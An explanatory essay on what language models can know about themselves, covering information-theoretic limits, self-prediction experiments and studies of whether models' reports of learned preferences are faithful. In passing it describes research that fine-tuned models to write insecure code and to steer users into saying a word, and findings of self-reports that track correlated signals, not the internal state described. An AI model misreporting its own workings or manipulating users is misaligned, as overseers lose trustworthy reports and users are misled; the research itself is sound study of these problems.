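# What a language model can know about itself, and from which sources

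## Where a model's information about itself can come from

A large language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. People often ask these assistants about themselves, including which model is answering, when its training data end, how sure it is, and why it preferred one option to another. A model's statements about itself, called self-reports, are fluent whether or not the model has any information to base them on. Some are correct because a developer trained the model on the right answer, some because the answer is in instructions the user doesn't see, and some by luck. For some questions, the running program contains nothing that could supply a correct answer, however capable it is.

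Knowing how a model produces an answer helps sort these cases, because a fact about the model can affect the answer only through one of the steps that produce it.

### From question to answer

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. They determine how the model turns input into output. Every conversation with a given version of a model normally uses the same weights, and nothing in the conversation changes them.

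The context is all the text the model is processing. It includes the user's question, any search results or other tool output, and everything the model has written so far. It often also includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that an operator places before the user's message and that the user usually can't see. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers.

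These lists pass through a stack of layers, 64 of them in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers publish its weights. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer uses an operation called attention to let later tokens draw on information from earlier ones, then transforms each token's list by further multiplication with the weights. The intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures give improbable tokens more of a chance. The software then adds the new token to the context and runs the computation again for the next one.

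A model's attention patterns and token probabilities can differ depending on whether it is recalling a fact or inventing one, but the usual interface shows users only the finished text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) calls this an observational gap, and it is a large part of why researchers are interested in self-reports. If a model could put some of those hidden numbers into words, its users would learn something they can't get from the text alone.

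The chip and software a model runs on also affect its answer. In theory, weights and context fix the probabilities exactly, but they do so only approximately in practice, because computers round as they calculate, the order of operations affects the last digits, and different chips and software add numbers in different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two tables of 10,000 numbers, where every entry is 0.02 in one and 0.005 in the other. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products should give exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 chip returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Such discrepancies accumulate inside a large model. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one combination of chip and software and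 56% on another.

So four things settle what a model answers: the weights, the context, the arithmetic that actually runs, and the sampling.

### Four sources

Facts about a model can lie in four kinds of place.

| Source | What lies there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever training left behind, both stated facts and dispositions | The developer's name, from training examples |
| Context | Text in front of the model | Today's date, from a system prompt |
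| The model's own behaviour | Regularities in what it writes or would write | A tendency to give long answers |
| The outside world | Records and circumstances apart from the running program | The building that houses the chips |

A source is a place where information can be found, so one fact may have several sources. A model's name, for example, may be in its weights, in the system prompt, in the developer's records and, faintly, in the style of its prose. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that the sentence "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", even when true, probably comes from fine-tuning data (examples used in a later, more targeted round of training) or from the prompt.

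The model's own behaviour overlaps with two other rows of the table. Text that the model has already written is part of its context, and a forecast of what it would write has to come from its weights. Behaviour still deserves a separate row because the fact about the model isn't stated anywhere, so someone has to infer it. When the evidence is text the model has written, an outsider can read the same text.

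Activations are harder to classify. About anything outside the computation, they hold only information that came from the weights, the context and the arithmetic, so they are an intermediate step rather than a fifth source. But some questions are about the activations themselves, such as which concept is active at this moment, and the activations determine the answers to those. Researchers can also change activations directly, as in concept injection, which adds a chosen pattern during a run. Such a change counts as part of the arithmetic because it is an extra step in the computation.

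In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, divided the subject differently, into self-knowledge, introspection and self-location. Self-knowledge is how much a model knows about the system that has its name. Introspection is whether some of that knowledge comes directly, without inference from training data or observation. Self-location is whether the model applies what it knows about the named system to its own predictions and actions. A model may have learned many facts about a system with a certain name and still fail to use them when a user asks about "you". Kokotajlo compares such a model's knowledge to a detailed map with no "you are here" marker.

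Grace Kind's *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection* (2025) sorts introspection by subject matter. Behavioural introspection concerns a model's future or hypothetical outputs, and stateful introspection concerns its activations. Architectural introspection would let a model report how many layers or attention heads it has, without training on the answer. Hardware introspection would let it report on the machine it runs on, such as whether the chip is a CPU or a GPU, how much memory it has, and whether it is currently overheating and slowing down. Kind thought some architectural introspection was attainable in theory but had trouble imagining hardware introspection. Kind suggests that "How would it even do that?" is a fruitful question, and it has a fairly exact answer.

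### The limit

Let *F* be a fact about the model, *Y* its answer, and *Z* the weights, context, arithmetic and sampling taken together. If *F* can affect *Y* only through *Z*, then once *Z* is fixed, *F* makes no difference to *Y*. This is a Markov chain, *F* → *Z* → *Y*.

Mutual information, *I*(*F*; *Y*), measures in bits how much seeing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *F*. It is zero when the two are unrelated and one bit when *Y* settles a fifty-fifty question. The information that *Z* and *Y* jointly carry about *F* breaks up in two ways:

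*I*(*F*; *Z*, *Y*) = *I*(*F*; *Z*) + *I*(*F*; *Y* | *Z*) = *I*(*F*; *Y*) + *I*(*F*; *Z* | *Y*)

The term *I*(*F*; *Y* | *Z*) is what *Y* adds about *F* for someone who already has *Z*. In a Markov chain it is zero. The term *I*(*F*; *Z* | *Y*) cannot be negative. What remains is

*I*(*F*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *Z*)

which is the data processing inequality. The answer carries no more information about the fact than the weights, context, arithmetic and sampling do.

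*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality to each stage of how a model produces answers in general, and the stages carry over well to self-reports. Relevant information can be missing from the input, lost between the input and the internal representation, or lost between the internal representation and the words, and later stages can't recover it.

More thinking does not raise this ceiling. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that computation cannot create information about an external mechanism, though it can make information already present easier to get at. A long chain of reasoning may help a model use a hint in its context, but it cannot supply the hint. A tool can supply new information. If the model runs a command that lists the machine's hardware, the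 output enters the context, which changes *Z* and raises the ceiling.

The limit can be stated without formulas. Two runs are matched if they have the same weights, context, arithmetic and sampling and differ only in the fact at issue. Matched runs produce the same answer, token for token, and that answer cannot be right in both. (If the random draws differ but follow the same rule, the two runs produce each possible answer equally often, so the answer still doesn't depend on the fact.) Whether the limit applies to a question about a model therefore depends on whether matched runs are possible. They are not possible for the number of layers, because changing it changes the computation, which is why Kind's architectural questions are at least open. Matched runs are easy to arrange for much of what goes on in the machine room.

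### Two data centres

Suppose a company runs the same model weights in two data centres, one northern and one southern, and sends each user to either with equal odds. Both use the same chips, software and system prompt. A user asks the model which data centre it is running in.

Rounding errors do not help here because, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), they can identify a model of GPU but not distinguish individual GPUs of that model. This assumes that the two centres also group requests in the same way, since the output can depend on how many requests a chip handles together and on a request's place among them.

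Let *p* be the probability that the model answers "northern". The runs are matched, so *p* is the same in both places. The model is right with probability *p* when the northern centre is serving and 1 − *p* when the southern one is, and its overall accuracy is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

Any property of the model that could affect its score does so only through *p*, which cancels. So a far larger model would also score 50%, as would one specially trained in introspection. The best available reply is that the odds are even, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the location.

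Now let the operator add a note to the system prompt that names the data centre and is right 90% of the time, whichever centre is serving. A model that copies the note is right 90% of the time. No strategy does better, because the note is the only thing in the run that varies with the fact. The information in the answer is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1. A model that heeds the note half the time and otherwise picks at random scores 70%, and its answer carries only about 0.12 bits, although the context is exactly as informative as before.

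A model's answers can also be accurate without carrying any information. If there is no note and 95% of users go to the northern centre, a model trained always to answer "northern" is right 95% of the time, but its answer carries zero bits because it never varies. A model's high score on questions about itself may therefore show only that its training reflected the usual case.

If the northern centre ran A100s and the southern one H100s, the arithmetic would differ and the runs would no longer match. Wimbauer and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the chip from a model's written replies alone. With three candidate chips and temperature zero, the classifiers were right every time, and 113 well-chosen prompts were enough to identify the chip and two layers of software. At temperature 0.9, average accuracy for the chip fell to 58%, against 33% for guessing. The type of chip therefore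 affects the text, but the classifiers detect this by comparing many replies with replies from reference machines. A model answering a single question about its chip has no such comparison available.

### Present, readable, relied upon

The chip example shows why the question of whether a model "has" a piece of information should be split into three. The first is whether the information is present anywhere in the run. The second is whether the model can read it out, that is, get it from weights or activations into words. The third is whether the report depends on the fact itself or on something that tends to accompany it.

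Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared the first two. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, altered its activations over one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that works from the activations, on the same trials. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the activations already contained the information, but the model could not yet report it. The probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

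The gap slightly overstates the probe's advantage, since the probe learned from 288 labelled examples in each round and the model had none. Readout also depended on the layer, with the finished model's score dropping from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Some of the information is present even without training, since the probe reached 37.2% in a network with random weights. Rubin and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds.

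Answering the third question requires an intervention. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report how strongly one of their own neurons (a single unit inside a layer) responds to a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in late layers and words well before the end of the text, the reports tracked the new value no better than chance. The models had relied on other signals that normally correlate with the neuron's value, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Testing on ordinary text would not reliably have exposed this. When the researchers included overwritten values in the training, the reports largely followed the neuron's value.

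Conversely, a model might report planted values correctly but natural ones badly, in which case it is probably detecting that something is odd rather than reading the neuron. Tang and colleagues therefore count a model's reports as faithful introspection only if they are accurate for both kinds of value.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) makes the same distinction in different terms. A description is faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if the process it describes causes it. In the paper's experiments with learned preferences, a model's choices became accurate well before its descriptions of them did. The note in the data-centre example illustrates the distinction. The answer changes when the note changes, but not when the run moves to the other building and the note stays the same. The report depends on the note, and on the building only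 so far as the operator keeps the note up to date.

### A past that leaves traces

An external fact about a model can become partly internal through training. For example, the developer's logs are the authoritative record of the order of a model's training data, but because training produces the weights, that order may also have affected them.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for a trace of training order by controlling the order themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another, with random strings in place of the names so that earlier training could not help. Probes could then distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probes, so the information was present in the model. After further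 fine-tuning on questions about training stages, the model itself named the stage with about 80% accuracy for people not included in that extra fine-tuning. After thirty more passes through all the data in mixed order, probe accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

It is less clear what the trace records, but it seems to reflect some blend of how recently and how much the model trained on a set, rather than anything like a calendar date. Retraining on an old set moved that set toward the "most recent" end of the scale, and so did tripling the amount of training on a set. A report based on the trace would presumably change if the developer trained longer on one batch, even if the order stayed the same. Other parts of a model's history leave no trace. If two training runs end in identical weights, nobody can tell from the model's later answers which run took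 place, so the matched-runs argument applies to the past as well as to the building.

### What counts as introspection

Most definitions of introspection are based on privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour or consulting outside evidence, while other people have to do one or the other. Beyond that, there is little agreement about what introspection should mean for a machine, as Robert Long, a co-author of *Looking Inward*, says in a reading list, *Internal experience machines*.

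An example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) illustrates the definitions: a model correctly describes itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to.

Binder and colleagues count a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The transformer sentence fails this test because it is in the training data, where the second model would find it.

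It also fails under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), which requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with no more computation. A stranger can guess "transformer" for nearly any language model with almost no computation. The paper replies to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had proposed that an accurate self-report is introspective whenever a causal process links it to the state it describes. Song and colleagues object with the example of a patient whose temperature is taken during sleep and who, on waking, is shown the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever is causally linked to the report, but nobody would call the report introspection.

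Lindsey sets four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. And the model must in some way represent that it is in the state, before or while reporting it. The model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but not grounded. The statement does depend on the architecture through the developers' knowledge, since if they had built another kind of network, they would presumably have trained the model on a different sentence. To exclude that route, one has to imagine changing the architecture while keeping the training examples fixed. The model would then still call itself a transformer.

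In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2026) proposes that the dependence should run in both directions, so that training a model to describe itself differently also changes what it does. The example of a model saying it is a transformer fails this test, because training the model to claim it is something else would not change its architecture.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A language model uses its activations for everything it does. When it labels a film review as positive, it is reading out an internal state, but no one considers this introspection on its representation of sentiment. They therefore also require second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation about another representation. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary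 program uses the values in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The transformer sentence meets neither condition, because a model can produce it from a stored phrase alone.

These definitions all classify the transformer the same way, but they differ on a harder case, the main experiment in *Looking Inward*. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number they would give is even. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model and had trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. By Binder and colleagues' definition, this is evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues count it as evidence of privileged access. Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling,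 because it concerns how the model would behave and not its current state. Singh and colleagues accept that it shows privileged access but deny that it shows introspection, because the model could work out internally what it would answer and then identify the property from that answer, without any second-order process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, citing both this finding and another in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

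How much the strictest condition matters depends on what the self-report is for. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. On their view, the rule does not introspect because it represents nothing about itself. An engineer who wants to know about tampering would still find it useful. Its output depends on the internal state it describes, and an outsider with only the text could not produce it. Those two properties make a workable working definition of introspection, which includes the threshold rule but excludes the trained sentence about transformers.

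## How it makes choices: preferences learned in training

If someone asks an assistant to choose between a large, noisy flat and a small, quiet one, it will pick one. Over many such choices a pattern emerges, such as quiet mattering much more than size. Usually nobody wrote that pattern down. The model learned it in training, and it is stored in the weights, so it is present in every conversation.

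Matched runs are impossible for learned preferences, because two models with different preferences have different weights. The information is therefore present in the run, so a correct report is possible in principle. Researchers can also identify the preference without relying on the model's report, by offering it choices and recording what it picks. The remaining questions are whether the model can put the preference into words and whether those words depend on the preference.

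### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues' hypothetical prompts address the first question. In one conversation they might ask a model to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation they ask what the second character of its answer to that question would have been, and the correct reply is "o". They asked for a property of the answer because a model could reproduce the answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording. They also asked whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

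Before fine-tuning, models were bad at predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, it scored 49.4% on types of task that were not in the fine-tuning data. Llama 3 70B rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

A model could improve in this way just by learning facts about its habits from the examples, and any other model could learn the same facts. The cross-prediction test is meant to rule this out by comparing the model with a second model trained on the same examples. Binder and colleagues ran the test with each model in turn as the target.

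| Model whose answers are the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one model being the better predictor. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, the older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did.

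Two further results are harder to explain by memorised examples. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models' predictions also tracked their less likely answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal gives "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while the model trained on another's behaviour reached only 21.3. After the self-prediction training, Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although the fine-tuning included no hypothetical questions about the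 new behaviour.

The models failed on longer outputs. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they had trouble even with the third word of a reply. The training also didn't consistently help with tasks less similar to those in the training, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by working out the answer internally and then identifying the relevant property. That would explain the failures, since a one-word answer fits into a single pass through the layers, while a story takes thousands. On this account, a model can work out its next word in advance but has no summary of how it tends to write stories.

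### Access or resemblance

One deflationary reading is that a model that simulates its answer is right about itself for the same reason that two copies of a program agree. Another model following the same procedure produces its own answer, which may differ. If so, accuracy depends on how similar the predictor is to the target, and no model is more similar to the target than the target itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built a test around this worry. (Siyuan Song also led the paper on privileged self-access described earlier.) They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

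ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

The second measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its two replies. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches model B's, even when B is nearly identical to A. The study tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their training's random seed.

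The models showed no such advantage, even over a nearly identical model. Within one model the correlation never exceeded 0.25, though both methods were mostly right about grammar. After Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar two models were, the match between a model and itself was a little worse than similarity alone predicted. They got the same result when they asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some of these texts were random strings of words, where no answer is correct and models have the most room to differ.

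This weakens the case for *Looking Inward*, which didn't control for similarity, but doesn't overturn it. Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder's models also did poorly before fine-tuning. Both findings are consistent with the readout being mostly absent until it is trained. The most informative experiment would be to run the cross-prediction test, including the training, between two models that differ only in their random seed.

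Newer cross-model comparisons have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own internals did so better than other models trained on the same target, including more capable ones. It also reports that models explained a target better the more similar they were to it, as the resemblance account predicts. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on claims about how they and the other model would behave. Both got better at predicting themselves, but in each case the other model, once trained on the same target, predicted it just as well. These are small models, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

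In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, without fine-tuning them, on four tasks called Introspect-Bench. In the first, a model predicts one of the first ten words of its own reply. In the second, it predicts the choice it would make on an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In the third, it identifies which of five similar questions produced one of its replies. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). The four tasks don't seem to measure a single ability, since Grok 4.1 Fast led on identifying the question and Llama 3.3 70B led on predicting words and choices. Almost every model scored over 90% on the clue task, so it hardly separates them.

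The dilemmas bear most directly on preferences, and also on Binder's failures with long outputs. GPT-5.2's forecast of what it would choose after reasoning was much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answer was. This could be foresight, or being asked for a forecast could make the model answer more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-32B, and their results support the second explanation. When they asked for a forecast, attention in one late layer spread more widely over the dilemma, which accounted for about a quarter of the shift in the answer. They conjecture that this wider spread is a broader analysis of the dilemma. They didn't control for similarity between models as Song and colleagues had, so the overall advantage may again be due to resemblance.

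Even if resemblance fully explains the predictions, they are still grounded in a useful sense, because the simulated answer comes from the same weights as the real one, and changing those weights would change both. The more serious limitation is that such a prediction covers only what the model will do, which anyone can find out by asking it the original question. A user who wants to know why the model preferred one flat needs a description of what drives its choices.

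### Habits that nobody described

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without ever describing the habit in the training data. One model learned to choose gambles over safe payments, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to steer the user into saying a particular word without saying it first. The researchers then asked the models about themselves with no examples in the context. According to *Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), the models reported their new tendencies with significant accuracy. The risk-seeking model tended to describe itself as risk-seeking.

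Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open models and looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. An adapter of the simplest possible form on a single layer was enough. The gambling model then described itself correctly in every reply and the insecure coder in 85% of replies. In the word game, the rates were 66% and 56% for the two target words.

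Bozoukov and colleagues got about the same scores when they replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations. The vector is the same for every question, so it can't work by examining any particular choice. It may just push the model towards the idea of risk, making both risky choices and the word "risk" more likely. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and each had little effect on the other's questions, so the fine-tuning doesn't appear to have activated a general ability to describe itself in the model.

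A model might also describe a broad habit correctly by guessing. Song and colleagues point out that ordinary training text may already link insecure code with people admitting that their code is dangerous. A model trained to write insecure code could then pick up the description from that link, without drawing on any information about itself. To rule this out, researchers need to test a preference that no text could have linked to a description.

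### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett and colleagues made up such preferences with a random number generator. They invented 100 characters, each facing one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a weight between −100 and 100, where a negative weight means that the character wants less of it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights.

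Macbeth's weights are random, so a model can't guess them from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth is as likely to want low ones. The model also can't work out the weights by rereading its choices, because the researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations. A model that reports the weights correctly must therefore have got them from what it retained from fine-tuning.

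A prompt from Atkinson and colleagues' follow-up illustrates the scoring. In it, Prometheus chooses between two hotels. Hotel A is 2.8 miles from the city centre and has a 458-square-foot room, 4.0 stars, a noise level of 37 decibels and a brand-new building. Hotel B is 4.9 miles out and has a 428-square-foot room, 3.1 stars, a noise level of 46 decibels and a two-year-old building. Almost anyone would choose A, which is better in every respect. The weights below, and the ranges used to scale the attributes, are invented for illustration.

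| Attribute | A minus B, as a share of the range | Hidden weight | Weight recovered from choices | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −0.21 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Room size | 0.06 | 20 | 30 | −20 |
| Guest rating | 0.225 | −40 | −50 | −40 |
| Noise | −0.18 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Age of building | −0.04 | −80 | −70 | 20 |

Multiplying each difference by its hidden weight and adding up gives

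60(−0.21) + 20(0.06) − 40(0.225) + 100(−0.18) − 80(−0.04) = −35.2

The total is negative, so this Prometheus prefers hotel B, largely because it is noisy and far away. The model trains on examples like this one.

The model may not learn the hidden weights exactly, so the next step is to find out which weights it actually uses. The researchers give it new pairs of hotels and fit a logistic regression to its choices. If *d*ᵢ is the scaled difference in attribute *i*, the regression assumes

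*P*(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ*w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ))

and finds the weights *w*ᵢ that best account for the choices. Atkinson and colleagues then rescale them so that the largest is 100 in size. This gives the fourth column of the table.

In another conversation, the researchers show the model two hotels and ask how heavily it is weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They repeat this and average the replies, which gives the last column. The score is the correlation between the last two columns, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *x* for the recovered weights and *y* for the reported ones, and means of 12 and 10,

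*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − 12)(*y*ᵢ − 10) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − 12)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − 10)²] = 6,900 / √(20,080 × 6,400) ≈ 0.61

Comparing the model's description with the recovered weights, rather than the hidden ones, tests whether the model describes what it does, not whether it learned the hidden weights. It did learn them in this example, where the hidden and recovered weights correlate at 0.99. Even with a score of 0.61, this imaginary model has the wrong sign for room size and the age of the building, though it gets noise, distance and guest rating roughly right.

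In the experiment, pooled over all characters and attributes, reported and recovered weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. A common-sense guess could also match the weights a model ended up using if fine-tuning had only partly replaced its ordinary preferences. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the same questions of the original models, which had not been fine-tuned. These models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, respectively, so common-sense guessing explains very little of the result.

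An outsider who can run the choice experiment still gets a more accurate picture of the model's preferences than the model's report gives, because the report is scored against a regression on the model's choices. But the report takes only a handful of questions, and the model produces it without a record of its choices.

### Where the preference sits

Atkinson and colleagues repeated this with Qwen3, a family of open models, so they could examine the models' internals. They trained adapters on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports. Their two scores are the correlations from the hotel example. Decision performance is the correlation between recovered and hidden weights, and faithfulness is the correlation between recovered and reported weights.

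Models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, reaching a decision performance of about 0.9. Only the largest began to report the random preferences accurately, and it did so late and suddenly, with a slightly tuned training recipe.

| Qwen3-32B | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model acted on the preference, so the preference was clearly in the weights, but the model could hardly report it. Something other than learning the preference must have changed by checkpoint 3000.

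At least part of the change was in where the preference sat in the model's layers. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the later checkpoint's behaviour responded five or six layers earlier than the first checkpoint's. They suggest that a model already has a mechanism for putting what it has computed into words, and that this mechanism can use a preference only if it appears in an early enough layer. To test this, they trained adapters on just the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. Its reports were poor when all layers could change, but became markedly more faithful under these restrictions. When only later layers could change, faithfulness stayed near zero or went negative. It is still unclear why training sometimes moves a preference to earlier layers, and why some faithfulness scores fall below zero, which also happened in the 4-billion and 8-billion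 models.

Atkinson and colleagues next tested whether faithful reports come from the same weights as the choices. They kept the two checkpoints fixed and trained a small extra adapter on each, using identical data for a single new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. Think of the small adapter as having a dial, β, that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). At each setting, the researchers measure a loss *L*, the distance between the model's output probabilities and those it gives with the adapter fully on. For each output *i* of each adapter matrix, let δᵢ be the number that it adds to the computation. Its attribution is approximately

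*a*ᵢ ≈ average over β of [δᵢ × ∂*L*/∂(βδᵢ)]

The derivative measures how much a small change in that contribution would alter the loss, and multiplying by δᵢ scales this to the contribution's actual size. Averaging over seven dial settings gives a better estimate than using just one, because each contribution's effect changes as the others are turned up. The attributions add up to roughly the whole effect of switching the adapter on.

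The researchers computed attributions once while the model made decisions and once while it reported weights, then measured the overlap between the two sets with cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reports also relied most on layer 38, but decisions relied most on layer 49, so the reports drew on a layer where the preference was mostly absent.

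This calculation compares the weights that produce the report with the weights that produce the choice. It doesn't check whether the reported numbers are right, so it would work equally well on reports in a code that nobody could read. It therefore tests grounding, whereas the correlation with choices tests only accuracy. Because attributions are estimates, the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the adapter's matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share.

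This is the best evidence so far that a model's description of its preferences can share a cause with its choices. But all the faithful models were built on the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier, so the later checkpoint's longer training might explain some of the difference. A comparison of characters that the earlier checkpoint reported well with those it reported badly found only a weak link between similarity and faithfulness (*r* = 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero). The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't yet be used to judge an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately through some process unrelated to its choices.

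Some of the pattern carried over to another family of models, Gemma 4. Only the 31-billion-parameter version combined good choices with faithful reports, and its faithful version also relied on earlier layers. It didn't show the delay, though, since in any given training run faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. The early dip in faithfulness was also absent in Qwen3-32B when the model could reason in text before it reported. A model that can write may be able to work through a few choices and infer its weights from them, even if its internal readout is poor.

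### A stored description

Training that changes what a model chooses might also store a description of the change, which the model could retrieve like any other fact. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) imagine that a model trained to seek risk suddenly stops seeking it. If the model had only stored the fact that it is risk-seeking, it would keep describing itself that way. They note that Betley and colleagues had already allowed that reports and behaviour might be "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues concede the same about reports of their random weights, and Singh and colleagues cite that concession as a reason not to count those reports as monitoring.

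The worry is realistic, because training a model on a behaviour can evidently easily lead it to describe that behaviour too. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 ordinary prompts with arbitrary words. Afterwards, the model could often say what its first word would be, although it had never been trained on that question. It seems to have associated the word with the prompt, and so also produced it when asked about the prompt.

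The results from inside Qwen3 count against the simplest version of the objection, in which the description and the preference are two separate records. Separate records wouldn't need the same weights, but in the faithful models the two tasks shared many of them. Shared weights don't establish that the model monitors its choices, though. If a shop's till and its sales assistant both use one price list, a change to the list changes both the bill and the assistant's answers, even if the assistant never watches a sale. The faithful models could well work the same way, with a single stored preference that serves both the choice and the report.

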